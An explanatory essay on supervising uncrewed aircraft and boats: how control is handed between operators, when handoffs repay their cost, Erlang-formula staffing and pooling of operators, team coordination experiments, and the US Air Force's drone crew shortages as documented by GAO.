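An operator with more work than time must postpone some of it or pass some to someone else, no matter how well software ranks her alerts. A handoff moves one vehicle to another operator or station, while a changeover puts a new operator in charge of everything at the same station. An operator can also transfer a single function, such as the camera, and keep directing the aircraft herself.

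When Tvaryanas reviewed handovers of uncrewed aircraft for the US Air Force in 2006, he knew of no human factors study specifically about them, so he relied on research from other fields, especially air traffic control. The comparison is imperfect because an air traffic controller's instructions are ultimately advice to a pilot, who remains legally responsible for the aircraft and can catch a mistake, whereas the supervisor of an uncrewed aircraft has nobody on board to do so.

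### Why control changes hands

Distance is one reason operators hand vehicles to each other. A satellite link can delay pictures and commands by a second or more, which is too long for steering by hand. Some military aircraft need manual control for takeoff and landing, so a crew near the runway launches the aircraft and then hands it to a distant station. Tvaryanas adds that a nearby station might also take over an aircraft that is damaged or about to fire a weapon close to friendly troops.

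One reason to hand an aircraft to another operator is that it can stay up for longer than a person can work. Tvaryanas suggests changing operators after 6 to 10 hours, though boredom may be a reason to rotate sooner.

For spare capacity, the most important reason to hand off a vehicle is workload. An operator whose aircraft all need her at once could pass one or more to colleagues with less to do, and Tvaryanas thinks this could be part of normal operations. If a single aircraft needs sustained attention, it could go to a supervisor or to someone on call, like the Predator pilot described earlier. Without such transfers, he writes, the operator has to adopt "triage-like procedures," meaning she has to choose which aircraft to neglect.

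Transferring one function can give similar relief. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad et al., 2016) describes a test with a ground robot that patrolled a border fence. When one person both drove the robot and watched the fence, that person took nine seconds on average to identify a hazard on the fence and missed 5 percent of the hazards. When one person drove and another watched, the observer took three seconds and missed 2 percent. But the robot sometimes stopped late, because the observer had to tell the driver about the hazard first.

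Only nine experienced operators took part, so the percentages are rough. The delay in stopping is easy to understand, though, and it suggests which functions an operator can safely lend. Someone else can work the camera while East circles a harbour, because its route hardly depends on what the camera shows. When East is following a boat, the camera operator has to keep talking to whoever directs the aircraft. Tvaryanas proposes letting the troops who want the pictures control the camera themselves, so they wouldn't have to ask an intermediary to point it.

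### A handoff step by step

If the coastal operator wants to pass the aircraft West to a colleague at another station, she has to offer it to him, and software could help her choose which colleague to ask. *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations*, by Wolter and Davikoff, describes a NASA study from May 2022 in which 13 pilots, air traffic controllers and a dispatcher discussed scenarios with large cargo drones. The participants imagined a tool that would track every pilot's workload and list those who could take another aircraft and already worked in the right area.

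The colleague then accepts or refuses the handover. The NASA participants wanted the colleague to be able to look at the flight before deciding, and to set a personal workload limit in the tool. This is a sensible precaution, since software may count operators as free when they are studying their displays.

An operator who accepts a vehicle needs a briefing. Wolter and Davikoff's participants thought that software could fill in a checklist with the aircraft's position, height, speed, clearances, faults and nearby traffic, and that the receiving pilot should verify every item. They also suggested that pilots keep notes on important events during a flight and pass them on with the aircraft.

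A checklist conveys an aircraft's state more easily than the operator's plan for it. *En Route Operational Errors* (Bailey, Pounds and Scarborough, 2008) describes the same problem when one air traffic controller takes over from another. The incoming controller should work out what the outgoing one was trying to do and project it forward, but he may instead rely on his own feel for the airspace and not realise that one aircraft has to turn within the next ten minutes. Similarly, if the coastal operator has slowed West so that it will reach a harbour just as South leaves, a colleague who sees only a slow aircraft may speed it up.

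Before control passes, the settings at the receiving station must match the aircraft's. Tvaryanas reports mishaps caused by improperly configured receiving stations. For example, if the new station's throttle were at idle while the aircraft was cruising, the engine could lose power at transfer. Software could compare the settings at both stations and block the transfer until they agree, but it would check only the settings its designers included.

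West then stops accepting commands from the first station and starts accepting them from the second. The colleague sends a harmless command, sees West carry it out and tells the coastal operator that he has control. She keeps watching briefly in case he has misunderstood something. In US air traffic control, the outgoing controller also stays to check on the newcomer, but Bailey and colleagues write that this usually lasts less than 30 seconds. The FAA's *Standard Operating Practice (SOP) for the Transfer of Position Responsibility* (2014) sets out steps for the briefing and transfer, partly because controllers brief one another in different ways.

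The radio link may fail partway through a handover. Suppose West reports to both stations that it has changed controllers, but only one report arrives. The two operators now disagree about who is in charge. More acknowledgements can't remove the doubt completely, because whoever sends the last message can't know whether it arrived. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem.

The aircraft itself can prevent the worst outcome, two people steering it at once. West could accept commands from only one station at a time, stay with the old station until it has received a complete transfer order, and circle safely if it then receives nothing from either. The operators might still be unsure for a while which of them has control. The coastal operator has to keep watching West until she knows, so a handoff that fails partway takes up her time without relieving her of any work.

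A handover transfers legal responsibility for the aircraft as well as physical control, and Wolter and Davikoff's participants could not agree on when that responsibility should pass to the new pilot.

### The first minutes after a transfer

A correct transfer can still leave the vehicle with someone who knows too little about it. Tvaryanas reports that changeovers have led to mishaps because the new operator understood the state of the aircraft's systems less well. He also describes 1959 research by Kidd and Kinkade in which air traffic controllers did markedly worse in the first five minutes after taking over. The drop in performance was about half as large if they had first worked in parallel with the outgoing controller, or had watched and listened.

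This is a good reason to overlap operators, but the overlap takes up someone's time. If performance is poor for the first five minutes after each changeover, an eight-hour shift with a new operator every 45 minutes contains 50 minutes of poor performance. Changing every two hours would reduce this to 15. Having each newcomer watch for five minutes beforehand would improve performance after the changeover, but it would take 50 minutes of a second person's time with 45-minute rotations and 15 with two-hour rotations. Army drone operators told researchers that they preferred long rotations because they felt they understood the tactical situation better.

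Records of real errors seem to support the experiment. Della Rocco (1999), in *The Role of Shiftwork And Fatigue in Air Traffic Control Operational Errors*, examined 3,222 FAA reports from 1988 to 1994. Nearly half the errors happened within 30 minutes of a controller starting work at a position, usually after a break. Tvaryanas adds that errors were most frequent in the first 15 minutes. Bailey and colleagues cite a later analysis by Lowry and others, in which each of the first three ten-minute periods contained 15 to 18 percent of all errors.

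However, every turn at a position includes a first ten minutes, but only the longest turns include a ninth ten-minute period. Suppose turns of 30, 60 and 90 minutes are equally common and controllers make errors at a constant rate throughout. One turn of each length adds up to 180 minutes, 30 of which fall within the first ten minutes of a turn. The first ten-minute period would then contain 17 percent of the errors, as would the second and the third, so half of all errors would occur in the first half-hour. These figures nearly match the recorded ones, even though taking over does not raise the error rate in this example.

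If every turn lasted two hours, however, the same records would mean that controllers made errors about three times as often in the first half-hour as afterwards. Lowry and others found their figures hard to interpret because they did not know the average time controllers spent on position. The records are therefore weak evidence for a changeover effect, and the main evidence for one is the 1959 research. Tvaryanas reports that Predator mishaps involving operator error also tended to come early in the duty period, which suggests a changeover effect in drone crews too but does not establish one.

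Bailey and colleagues write that past efforts to reduce early errors in air traffic control concentrated on the briefing, and that none reversed the trend. This would be expected if the trend came partly from the lengths of controllers' turns. They propose instead that a checklist cannot show whether the incoming controller is mentally ready. They also distinguish replacing a colleague from stepping in to reduce a colleague's workload, and transfers with enough time from those under time pressure.

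At the end of a shift, both operators can choose a quiet moment to hand over a vehicle and talk for as long as they need, but an operator who hands one over because she is overloaded has to brief someone when she has the least time to do it.

### When a handoff repays its cost

Suppose an aircraft has a problem that takes half of the operator's attention, and handing the aircraft to a colleague takes five minutes of full attention from each of them. Handling the problem herself for ten minutes would also take the equivalent of five minutes of her full attention, so the handoff saves her time only if the problem lasts longer than ten minutes. In general, the break-even time is the first operator's handoff time divided by the share of her attention that the vehicle needs.

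The table counts from the start of the handoff and assumes that the five minutes include looking after the aircraft in the meantime.

| Problem lasts | Sender's time if she keeps it | Sender's time if she hands it off | Receiver's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
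| 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 32.5 minutes |

The handoff never reduces the total work. For a half-hour problem, the sender saves 10 minutes and the receiver spends 17.5, so together they work 7.5 minutes more than the sender would have alone. If she also has to take the aircraft back, and that takes her as long as handing it over, she saves time only if the problem lasts more than 20 minutes. She will rarely know at the start how long the problem will last.

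The operator receiving a vehicle needs enough free time to supervise it. Suppose East suddenly needs 50 percent of the coastal operator's time instead of its usual 15. Her other three aircraft still take 45 percent, so she is 95 percent busy. If she gives East to a colleague who is already 60 percent busy, he will have more work than he can do. If she keeps East and gives him West, she will be 80 percent busy and he will be 75 percent busy. With two such colleagues, she could give West to one and North to the other, which would leave her 65 percent busy and each of them 75 percent busy.

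Small amounts of spare capacity at several desks are therefore useful only if the operator can divide her work to fit them. Most of the pilots in the NASA study also preferred to keep the aircraft with the problem and pass on the ordinary ones, though their reason was that an ordinary flight takes less explaining. They made an exception for busy airspace, because a faulty aircraft cruising between airports may be quicker to explain than a healthy one approaching a crowded airport.

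Keeping the troubled aircraft is a good rule only if ordinary ones are quick to hand over, because ordinary aircraft need little attention and passing one on saves time slowly. If handing over West still takes five minutes, the operator recovers that time only after 33 minutes, because West needs just 15 percent of her time. If the handoff took a minute and a half, she would recover the time in ten minutes.

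Tvaryanas suggests nearly the opposite for rare emergencies. Specialist teams would rehearse them and take control of a damaged or malfunctioning aircraft. He says this approach has worked in the US space programme. A specialist knows more about the fault than the original operator but less about the situation, so is probably the better choice for a long engine problem over open sea, but not for a fault that needs a response within two minutes.

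The timing of a handoff also affects how long the operator takes to catch up. If the coastal operator waits until East's problem has begun before she hands over West, the other three aircraft produce four minutes of work during the five-minute handoff. She then has only 20 percent of her time left for this backlog, so clearing it takes 20 minutes. If a warning lets her hand over West beforehand, the backlog is 2.25 minutes, and she clears it in about four. The NASA participants thought dispatchers could give such warnings by watching for bad weather, heavy traffic and runway closures.

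Routine handoffs need to be much shorter than the one in the table. Wolter and Davikoff assumed that each pilot would handle one phase of flight, so that pilots would not need to know the weather and traffic along entire routes. A flight could then change hands four times, from a ground pilot to a pilot for the airspace around the airport, to a cruise pilot, to a pilot for the airspace around the destination, and finally to a ground pilot there. If each handoff took five minutes from both pilots, the flight would take 40 minutes of pilots' time in handoffs alone, but a pilot who supervises five aircraft has only 24 minutes for each two-hour flight.

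This explains why participants disagreed about overlap. Some proposed that the incoming pilot watch the flight before taking over and the outgoing pilot watch for a while afterwards, in line with the air traffic research. Others objected that this would limit how many aircraft each pilot could handle. They agreed more on seating pilots together by region, so that the next pilot could look over a colleague's shoulder and would already know the local weather and traffic.

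All of these are experts' opinions about a system that did not yet exist, and nobody in the study handed over an aircraft. The opinions are more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting how many aircraft a pilot could supervise.

### Sharing a pool of drones

*Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* (Fern, Draper and colleagues, 2018) tested a lighter handoff with six pairs of people. Each pair shared three or five simulated drones for eight minutes at a time. One person watched a building in a city and the other watched a suburban road. They marked civilian vehicles, tracked military ones and fired on any that acquired a gun, but only after confirming the target with a second drone. Someone who needed another drone pressed a request button, and control passed instantly if the partner approved.

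Pairs of participants scored 62 percent of the possible points with five drones and 55 percent with three. Fern and colleagues conclude that the participants moved drones to wherever the work was most urgent. The experiment shows that people can share drones this way, but not how much the sharing helped, because it included no pairs who had to keep the drones they started with. The extra drones may have been useful even if the participants never handed them to each other.

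Conditions also favoured quick transfers. Both people could see the video and flight path of every drone, including their partner's, so the receiver already knew much of what a briefing would have covered. The pairs were friends or colleagues who played a lot of video games. Tvaryanas cites a study of three-person drone crews that generally needed four 40-minute missions to reach their best performance. Two operators who work together for only a single handoff have no time to develop a routine.

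Software may help operators choose which drone to transfer. Porat and colleagues had seen experienced operators struggle to coordinate when sharing drones, and they helped develop Castling Rays, an aid that shows which drone has the best view of an operator's target. They think it is probably the most successful of their tools for passing drones around a team.

Fern and colleagues had less success when they gave their pairs a similar aid along with two other camera tools. Pairs scored 48 percent with the tools, 62 percent without them and 66 percent with different software that took over whole tasks, such as watching a road. Because the pairs received all three tools together, we cannot tell whether the castling aid itself did any harm. Unlike Porat's operators, who had years of practice, the participants were new to the work, and Fern and colleagues suggest that they did not recognise when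 the tools would help.

Porat and colleagues saw problems in teams that suggest caution about treating extra operators as spare capacity. They compared three operators sharing three drones with one operator who controlled all three with the help of extra software. All had to report vehicles entering and leaving a building. The team missed 1 percent of the vehicles and the single operator missed 3 percent, but the team reported the same vehicle more than once in 25 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for the single operator. The mission took 13 minutes to settle down with the team and three and a half minutes with the single operator. When four operators shared four drones, they talked constantly.

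The single operator's extra software accounts for some of these differences. In a simpler comparison without that software, two operators with two drones still produced three times as many repeated reports as one operator with the same drones. The pairs described the mission as calm, even boring, so they had attention to spare, but they duplicated some work because neither operator knew what the other had already reported. A unit that relies on colleagues' free time needs to make clear who is dealing with what.

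### Passing drones between services and countries

Trevithick reports that the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps want their operators to be able to exchange control of combat drones seamlessly in future operations, and that they are coordinating closely on common control systems. The Navy could then hand control of one of its drones to an Air Force pilot who was better placed to use it.

Trials suggest that handing over control is technically achievable. Defense Advancement's *Live Airborne Exchange of UAS Control* describes a demonstration by the British defence company QinetiQ in which two helicopter crews passed control of drones between them. Royal Navy aircrew gave the drones mission instructions from commercial tablets after a short training programme. The demonstration shows that crews can quickly learn to exchange control, but not how well they would manage if one crew were overloaded.

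Vehicles and stations from different makers also need a common set of messages. *Interoperability of Armed Forces Unmanned Systems* reports that NATO has standards for this, but none that covers land, sea and air vehicles together. STANAG 4817, a control station standard that would cover all three, was still in development at the time. The paper describes the INTERACT project's proposals for controlled handovers between stations and for one standard station that could direct several kinds of vehicle.

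A common standard for describing an aircraft's settings would make it easier to match two stations, which is the step at which mishaps have occurred. It would help less with the briefing, because a pilot who receives another service's drone in the middle of a fight would still have to learn its fuel, weapons and orders while flying her own aircraft. The pilot handing it over is probably in the same fight, so both may be at their busiest.

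### When everyone is busy at once

Handoffs help least when a single event overloads every operator at once. Suppose three operators each supervise four aircraft and are each busy 60 percent of the time. Fog then covers all three areas, and every aircraft needs 50 percent more attention. Each operator is now busy 90 percent of the time, which leaves six free minutes an hour each, or 18 in total. A five-minute handoff occupies two operators, so it takes ten minutes of their combined time. Two handoffs would take more free time than the three operators have, and would only move aircraft from one overloaded operator to another.

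An operator in a region without fog may have time to take over an aircraft, but she knows less about the area. If she and the sender each need eight minutes for the handoff instead of five, and the aircraft now takes 22.5 percent of the sender's time, the break-even time rises from 22 minutes to 36. The handoff is worthwhile for fog that lasts all afternoon but not for a brief squall.

Operators seated together by region, as the NASA participants wanted, can brief each other quickly because they share the same weather and traffic, but for the same reason they are likely to be overloaded at the same time. A unit could keep the regional groups for routine handoffs and arrange in advance which distant group would help in an emergency that affects a whole region. That group could keep the region's map and weather on one of its screens, so that its operators would already know something about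 conditions there.

Operators can also reduce their workload in advance. If they know that fog is coming, they can bring some aircraft home or send them to circle somewhere safe. This sacrifices surveillance, but no other operator has to take over the aircraft. Cargo airlines can similarly reduce workload by delaying departures. That may be one reason the NASA participants gave little support to keeping supervisors or standby pilots free to receive aircraft, which they considered an inefficient use of people. A military unit has less freedom to postpone flights, so in an emergency that affects several operators at once, it may have to rely on operators who were not controlling any vehicles when the emergency began.

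## Staffing slack: how many operators a unit needs

Keeping some operators free for emergencies is the most direct form of staffing slack. The number of people a unit then needs on each shift depends on whether its vehicles can wait for an operator. A shortage of operators lengthens the queue when vehicles can wait, and leaves some events unattended when they cannot.

### Events that cannot wait

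Suppose 12 uncrewed boats an hour enter a crowded harbour at random times, and each needs an operator's full attention for ten minutes. The boats cannot stop outside, so if every operator is busy when one arrives, it enters unsupervised. Together, the boats need 120 minutes of attention an hour, the full working time of two operators.

The Danish engineer Agner Erlang solved this problem in 1917 for telephone calls that failed when every line was busy. If demand equals the full time of a operators and k are on duty, the share of events that nobody attends to is

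B = (a<sup>k</sup> / k!) / (1 + a + a<sup>2</sup>/2! + … + a<sup>k</sup>/k!)

This is the Erlang loss formula. Each term in the denominator corresponds to a number of busy operators, from zero to k, and its share of the total is the fraction of time that exactly that many are busy. Over a long period, the number of busy operators must rise from one to two, for example, as often as it falls from two to one. Boats arrive at the same rate however many operators are busy, but two busy operators together finish jobs twice as often as one. Each term is therefore the previous one multiplied by a and divided by the new number of busy operators.

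With three operators on duty and a demand of two, the terms are 1, 2, 2 and 1.33, which add up to 6.33. All three operators are busy for 1.33/6.33 of the time, or 21 percent. Because boats arrive at random, 21 percent of them arrive while all three are busy.

| Operators on duty | Boats unattended | Unattended per hour | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 4.8 | 60% |
| 3 | 21% | 2.5 | 53% |
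| 4 | 9.5% | 1.1 | 45% |
| 5 | 3.7% | 0.4 | 39% |
| 6 | 1.2% | 0.1 | 33% |

A unit staffed for average demand would have two operators and miss 40 percent of the boats, even though each operator would be free 40 percent of the time, because operators cannot save idle time for busy periods. With five operators, the unit would miss one boat in 27, but anyone who looked only at utilisation would think it badly overstaffed.

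Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024), in *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, applied the formula to remote supervisors of self-driving cars. They simulated a day's traffic at 1,097 highway merge points in three California counties. A car needed a supervisor only if it and another vehicle could both reach the merge point within a set time. This required more than 99 percent fewer supervisors than putting one in every car.

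The reduction is so large because merging takes up a small part of a journey and the cars handled everything else alone. The model also assumes that a free supervisor can take charge at once, but the operator of a surveillance aircraft may first need half a minute to read its display. Hickert and colleagues also require demand to be less than one supervisor can handle. The loss formula works without this condition because unattended events disappear instead of forming a queue.

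A unit can also reduce the number of events. In *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (Hickert, Li and Wu, 2021), self-driving cars on the highway made room for those merging, so fewer merges needed a supervisor. Hickert, Li and Wu concluded that preventing the need for supervision is more powerful than adding supervisors. In the harbour, halving demand would cut the unattended share with three operators from 21 to 6 percent. Adding a fourth operator instead would cut it only to 9.5 percent, but adding two would cut it more than halving demand would.

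### Why a large team needs less slack

Ten such harbours employ 50 operators on every shift if each has its own five, but 26 can achieve the same result if the harbours share them.

| Harbours sharing operators | Demand in full-time operators | Operators on duty | Boats unattended | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 3.7% | 39% |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 3.0% | 48% |
| 5 | 10 | 15 | 3.6% | 64% |
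| 10 | 20 | 26 | 3.7% | 74% |

Sharing operators in this way, called pooling, reduces the number of spare operators needed per harbour because a rush in one harbour often coincides with a lull in another. If there were always enough operators, the number busy at any moment would have a standard deviation equal to the square root of its average. That is 1.4 for an average of two and 4.5 for an average of 20, so a tenfold increase in average demand only about triples the fluctuations. The single harbour needs three operators beyond its average demand, and the pool of ten harbours needs six.

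Much of the saving comes from pooling the first few harbours. Pooling five reduces the staff from five operators per harbour to three, and pooling ten reduces it to 2.6.

The operators in the largest pool are also busy 74 percent of the time, which is above the level at which several studies found slower responses. The formula leaves out this slowing because it assumes that a free operator always notices the next boat. Three more operators would reduce utilisation to 68 percent and the unattended share to 1.3 percent.

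### What limits pooling

An operator in the pool may have to supervise a boat in a harbour she hardly knows. If this makes each task 25 percent longer, 26 operators miss 12 percent of the boats. The pool then needs 32 operators to miss fewer than 4 percent, which is still far fewer than 50. Pooling would lose its advantage only if tasks took more than twice as long.

This calculation covers only time. An operator who does not know about a sandbank may run the boat aground even if the task takes only ten minutes. Handing over a vehicle mid-task also takes time from both operators, so a pool works best when one person handles each event from start to finish. Since groups of five harbours achieve most of the saving, a unit could use several groups of that size so that operators can learn the waters they cover.

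When workload rises at every site at once, performance drops more in a pool than in separate teams. Suppose fog covers all ten harbours and each boat needs 50 percent more of an operator's time. Separate teams of five then miss 11 percent of the boats, while the pool of 26 misses 22 percent. On ordinary days the pool does as well as the separate teams with much less slack because the harbours are busy at different times, but the fog makes them all busy at once.

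With 32 operators, the pool would miss 9.6 percent in the fog, slightly fewer than the separate teams, and its operators would be busy 62 percent of the time on an ordinary day. Pooling therefore still requires fewer operators, as long as the unit sizes the pool for a bad day.

### Is a team equal to the sum of its members?

The formula treats operators as interchangeable and assumes that dividing the work among them takes no effort. Cummings and Mekdeci (2009), in *Modeling multiple human operators in the supervisory control of heterogeneous unmanned vehicles*, asked whether a team's effort equals the sum of its members' efforts. Their simulation of a team reproduced the results of three-person human teams in all four experimental conditions, but they wanted more data before relying on its predictions.

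Gao, Cummings and Solovey (2015), in *Designing for Robust and Effective Teamwork in Human-Agent Teams*, examined how the people in that experiment worked together. Ten three-person teams each controlled nine simulated vehicles: three for scouting, three for delivering aid and three for attacking threats. A scout had to identify each contact before another vehicle could help or attack it. In specialist teams, each operator controlled all three vehicles of one kind, while in all-round teams, each controlled one of every kind and could handle any contact. The 16 contacts in a session appeared either at 30-second intervals or in two bunches.

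Specialist teams did better than all-round teams when contacts arrived steadily, but worse when contacts arrived in bunches. This fits the argument for pooling, because a rush of aid deliveries can overwhelm the only person who makes them. The paper also reports that specialists were faster overall, but the test statistic it prints is too small to be significant, so that advantage is uncertain.

All-round teams lost time by duplicating work. They sent two vehicles to the same contact an average of 16.7 times per session, compared with 9.8 for specialist teams. In one case, an operator sent vehicles to three contacts that his colleagues had already claimed. For a time, all three of his vehicles were idle while another contact had nobody assigned to it. The team had spare capacity, but its members did not know where it was needed.

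A second experiment with 24 all-round teams tested two displays meant to make coordination easier. One turned a contact's icon white once somebody had claimed it, and the other listed unclaimed contacts. With both displays, teams took an average of 242 seconds to deal with each contact, compared with 292 seconds without them, and sent five chat messages per session instead of nearly 14. Much of the work of coordinating was therefore finding out what colleagues were doing, which software could do for them.

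Adding a second person can also leave output almost unchanged. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* (2010), Whetten, Goodrich and Guo had 48 people search a simulated site for explosives, 16 alone and 32 in pairs. With six bomb-sniffing robots, a person alone found five bombs in 20 minutes and a pair found about seven. When they also had eight mine-sweeping robots, a person alone found 28 mines and a pair found 30.5.

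Whetten and colleagues attribute this to limits in the task. The bombs were in only five buildings, so using more robots at once did not speed up the search much. They call this "task saturation," as distinct from operator saturation. Most of the mines lay near building entrances. After people had cleared those, the rest were harder to find and mattered less, which the paper calls "task diffusion."

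Working in pairs did make the job easier. In the test with both kinds of robot, each member of a pair answered 42 percent more questions from a simulated commander than a person working alone, and reported 27 percent less time pressure. Whetten and colleagues suggest that the pairs had spare capacity they could not use in the task. A commander who measured only bombs and mines would see the second operator as largely wasted. But the pairs never faced a sudden increase in demands, so the experiment does not show how well they would have used that capacity in an emergency.

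The researchers then simulated how spare capacity might affect output. Each robot needed attention a tenth of the time, so the fan-out was ten, but total output was highest when operators supervised five robots and left half their capacity free. Two operators with five robots each outperformed one with ten, even after a 20 percent deduction for communication.

The 50 percent figure depends heavily on the model. A fully loaded operator raises each simulated robot to only a tenth of its best possible performance before leaving it, so extra attention can still help a great deal. The model also leaves out mistakes and any performance lost by switching between robots. In the MIT study of low workload, however, busier operators sometimes disrupted vehicles that were doing well.

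Neither team experiment settles whether operators should share a pool of vehicles or each have their own. In the experiment that Gao and colleagues describe, operators in all-round teams shared the contacts, but each kept three vehicles. The explosives search experiment compared pairs who shared every robot with a person working alone. A direct test would give the same number of people the same vehicles and change only who may control each one.

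### Ten pilots for one patrol

Air Force drone units have long planned for about ten pilots per patrol, where a patrol means keeping one aircraft over a region almost continuously. The units need that many pilots mainly to cover the hours, so the ratio does not imply generous slack.

A year has 8,760 hours. A pilot who works 40 hours a week for 45 weeks is available for 1,800 of them, so five pilots could barely keep one person at the controls around the clock if they did nothing else. But they also have to train, attend briefings and do administrative work. The table shows how much time different crew ratios leave for these duties.

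| Pilots per patrol | Hours a week at the controls | Hours a week for everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.5 | 20.5 |
| 8.5 | 22.9 | 17.1 |
| 7 | 27.8 | 12.2 |
| 6 | 32.4 | 7.6 |

Cutting a unit from ten pilots to seven, a 30 percent reduction, leaves each pilot with 40 percent less time outside patrol flying. Cutting to six leaves 63 percent less. The unit can still fly the same patrol in both cases, so the loss first appears as less training and longer working weeks.

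None of these ratios provides slack within a shift. If the aircraft suddenly needs a second pilot, the other nine may be asleep, on leave or in a classroom. The unit needs about ten more pilots to keep one more on duty around the clock. At the same ratio, the harbour's five operators per shift require 50 employees, and the pool for ten harbours requires 260 instead of 500. Having each pilot fly several aircraft would lower these numbers, but the unit would still need to cover nights, leave and training.

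### How the Air Force ran short

In 2014, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined how the Air Force had settled on ten pilots per Predator patrol. The Air Force had based that number on commanders' experience and kept it after a 2008 study recommended nine. But the study left out several tasks, including launching and recovering aircraft and evaluating flight safety. Headquarters officials told the GAO that the ratio should probably be higher.

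Units had fewer than ten pilots per patrol. Their ratios varied between 7 and 8.5 and sometimes fell to 6, because the Air Force had chosen to fly more patrols with the people it had. Officials said that they had tried to refuse some requests from commanders for this reason, but that the Joint Staff, which settles such disputes, had overruled some of the refusals. The Air Force had not set a minimum ratio, so it had no agreed threshold for refusing requests.

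Training suffered. One unit flew about 19,600 hours of combat missions in fiscal year 2013 but only about 940 hours of training. The Air Force also reassigned instructors from its drone school to fly patrols, which reduced the number of new pilots the school could train. In Air Force surveys, more than 57 percent of respondents said they worked over 50 hours a week.

On 30 November 2015, the Air Force made ten crews per patrol the minimum, according to the follow-up notes in GAO's *Air Force*. Officials had considered the same figure too low as a target. A 2017 staffing standard confirmed the minimum and also included the number of support staff a unit needs.

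The service also reduced the workload by cutting the number of patrols from 65 to 60, as the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force approves RPA initiatives* reports. It planned to give crews one period away from combat for every two in it. At that ratio, keeping two squadrons in combat continuously requires three squadrons. In January 2017, the Air Force chief of staff approved a policy of planned time away from combat.

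GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020) reports that the Air Force had 908 of its 1,168 authorised drone pilots in August 2015 and 1,320 of 1,652 in September 2019. It gained 412 pilots, but its requirement also grew, so the shortfall fell only from 22 to 20 percent. The shortfall in sensor operators was 28 percent. Part of the added requirement was for the new policy itself, so the Air Force may have had more crews per patrol in 2019 than in 2014 even though it missed its target.

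The school was still a bottleneck. The Air Force had calculated how many instructors it needed for a 49-day course, but the course now took 83 days. Only 75 percent of pilot instructor posts and 58 percent of sensor operator instructor posts were filled, and in July 2019 a fifth of the required instruction did not take place. Such a shortage lasts for years because a unit cannot hire experienced drone crews quickly and has to take its instructors from the same small group.

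According to the U.S. Air Force's *Changing the MQ-9 Employment Paradigm*, the first squadron left combat for 60 days on 1 October 2020 and used the time to train for rarer missions such as combat search and rescue. By June 2024 the policy was in place for drone crews. Officials told GAO that high retention and reduced requirements made this possible, so the slack came partly from a fall in demand.

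A squadron away from combat for training is a different kind of reserve from an operator on call. It could reinforce the other squadrons in a weeks-long campaign, but it could not take over an aircraft within two minutes.

### More combat squadrons in 2025

Demand for the MQ-9 Reaper has since risen again. O'Shea reports in *11th ATKS officially becomes part of 25th ATKW* that a squadron in Nevada flew in combat for the first time on 13 October 2025. The squadron had trained crews to take off and land the aircraft by hand, but Reapers can now do both automatically, so crews no longer need that training. The squadron became a combat unit in 18 weeks, grew considerably and began to operate around the clock. Some of its people came from other drone units.

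The U.S. Air Force had also reactivated a second squadron at the same base on 18 September, after more than five years without operations. Earlier Reapers needed a separate crew within sight of the runway, according to Task & Purpose, and automation removes that job too. The Air Force has used at least some of the people freed by this change to fly more combat missions. Better automation therefore did not necessarily create slack, but the new squadrons may have some, since the announcements do not give their crew ratios.

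*Heavy losses of MQ-9 Reaper to factor in future plans to divest* (Stassis, 2026) describes a debate in Congress over whether to halt the Reaper's retirement. A possible successor would fly in numbers large enough to absorb losses and still overwhelm defences (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon to explore cheaper replacements for the MQ-9 Reaper*). Today's crew ratio could not support such a fleet. Keeping 100 aircraft on continuous patrol with ten pilots each would take 1,000 pilots, and the whole Air Force had 1,768 drone pilots in December 2019. Each operator would need to supervise many aircraft, so the number of operators on duty at any moment would matter more.

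### Rules on operator load

The minimum of ten crews protects pilots' time over a year, but it does not limit how busy an operator may be during a shift or how many vehicles she may supervise. A unit could meet the minimum and still leave every operator on duty with no spare time.

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires systems to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. This requirement is relevant to staffing because an operator who reaches a request after its veto period has expired has exercised no judgement over it. But "appropriate" is too imprecise for a planner to use in deciding between three operators and five.

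### Is the slack worth its cost?

Keeping one more pilot on duty at all hours takes about ten more pilots. In 2014, the Air Force estimated that the first stage of a drone pilot's training cost $65,000, which comes to $650,000 for ten pilots. Retention bonuses of up to $35,000 each could add up to $350,000 a year. Salaries, later training and sensor operators would cost extra.

When trained people are scarce, the greater drawback of holding some in reserve is losing the work they could do elsewhere. The same ten pilots could sustain another patrol. In 2016 Gen. Herbert Carlisle, who then led Air Combat Command, told senators of "an insatiable demand" for drone forces. A commander who keeps a pilot in reserve knows what surveillance he is giving up, but the emergency that would justify the reserve may never happen.

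The Air Force's experience gives this objection some support. The Air Force increased its patrols from 12 in 2006 to about 60 in 2015, although for much of that time it had fewer crews than it thought necessary. Holding some of those crews in reserve would have meant flying fewer patrols. GAO warned in its 2014 audit that low crew ratios harm safety, but it cited an Air Force policy instruction rather than a comparison of accident rates.

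But units that ran short lost training, and many sensor operators left. In the 2017 fiscal year, only 42 percent of those finishing their first term re-enlisted. The figure rose to 64 percent by May 2019, after the Air Force introduced extra pay. This is good evidence that units need enough crews to cover the year. It is weaker evidence that each shift needs a spare operator, because the problems came from long hours and constant combat duty, not from surges that nobody was free to handle.

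The value of slack within a shift depends on what happens to the events that nobody attends to. In the harbour example, a fourth operator reduces the number of boats entering unsupervised by 33 a day, a fifth by another 17 and a sixth by another 7. Each added operator requires about ten more employees. If one unsupervised entry in a hundred ends in a collision, the fourth operator prevents a collision every three days and the sixth prevents one every two weeks. If boats nearly always enter safely without supervision, even the fourth operator may not justify ten more employees.

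The interruptible work suggested earlier as a remedy for boredom could also recover part of the cost. Training is an obvious choice because Air Force units lacked it. Crews on patrol were able to train only when it fitted around their combat missions, but an operator with no vehicles to supervise could practise emergencies in a simulator.
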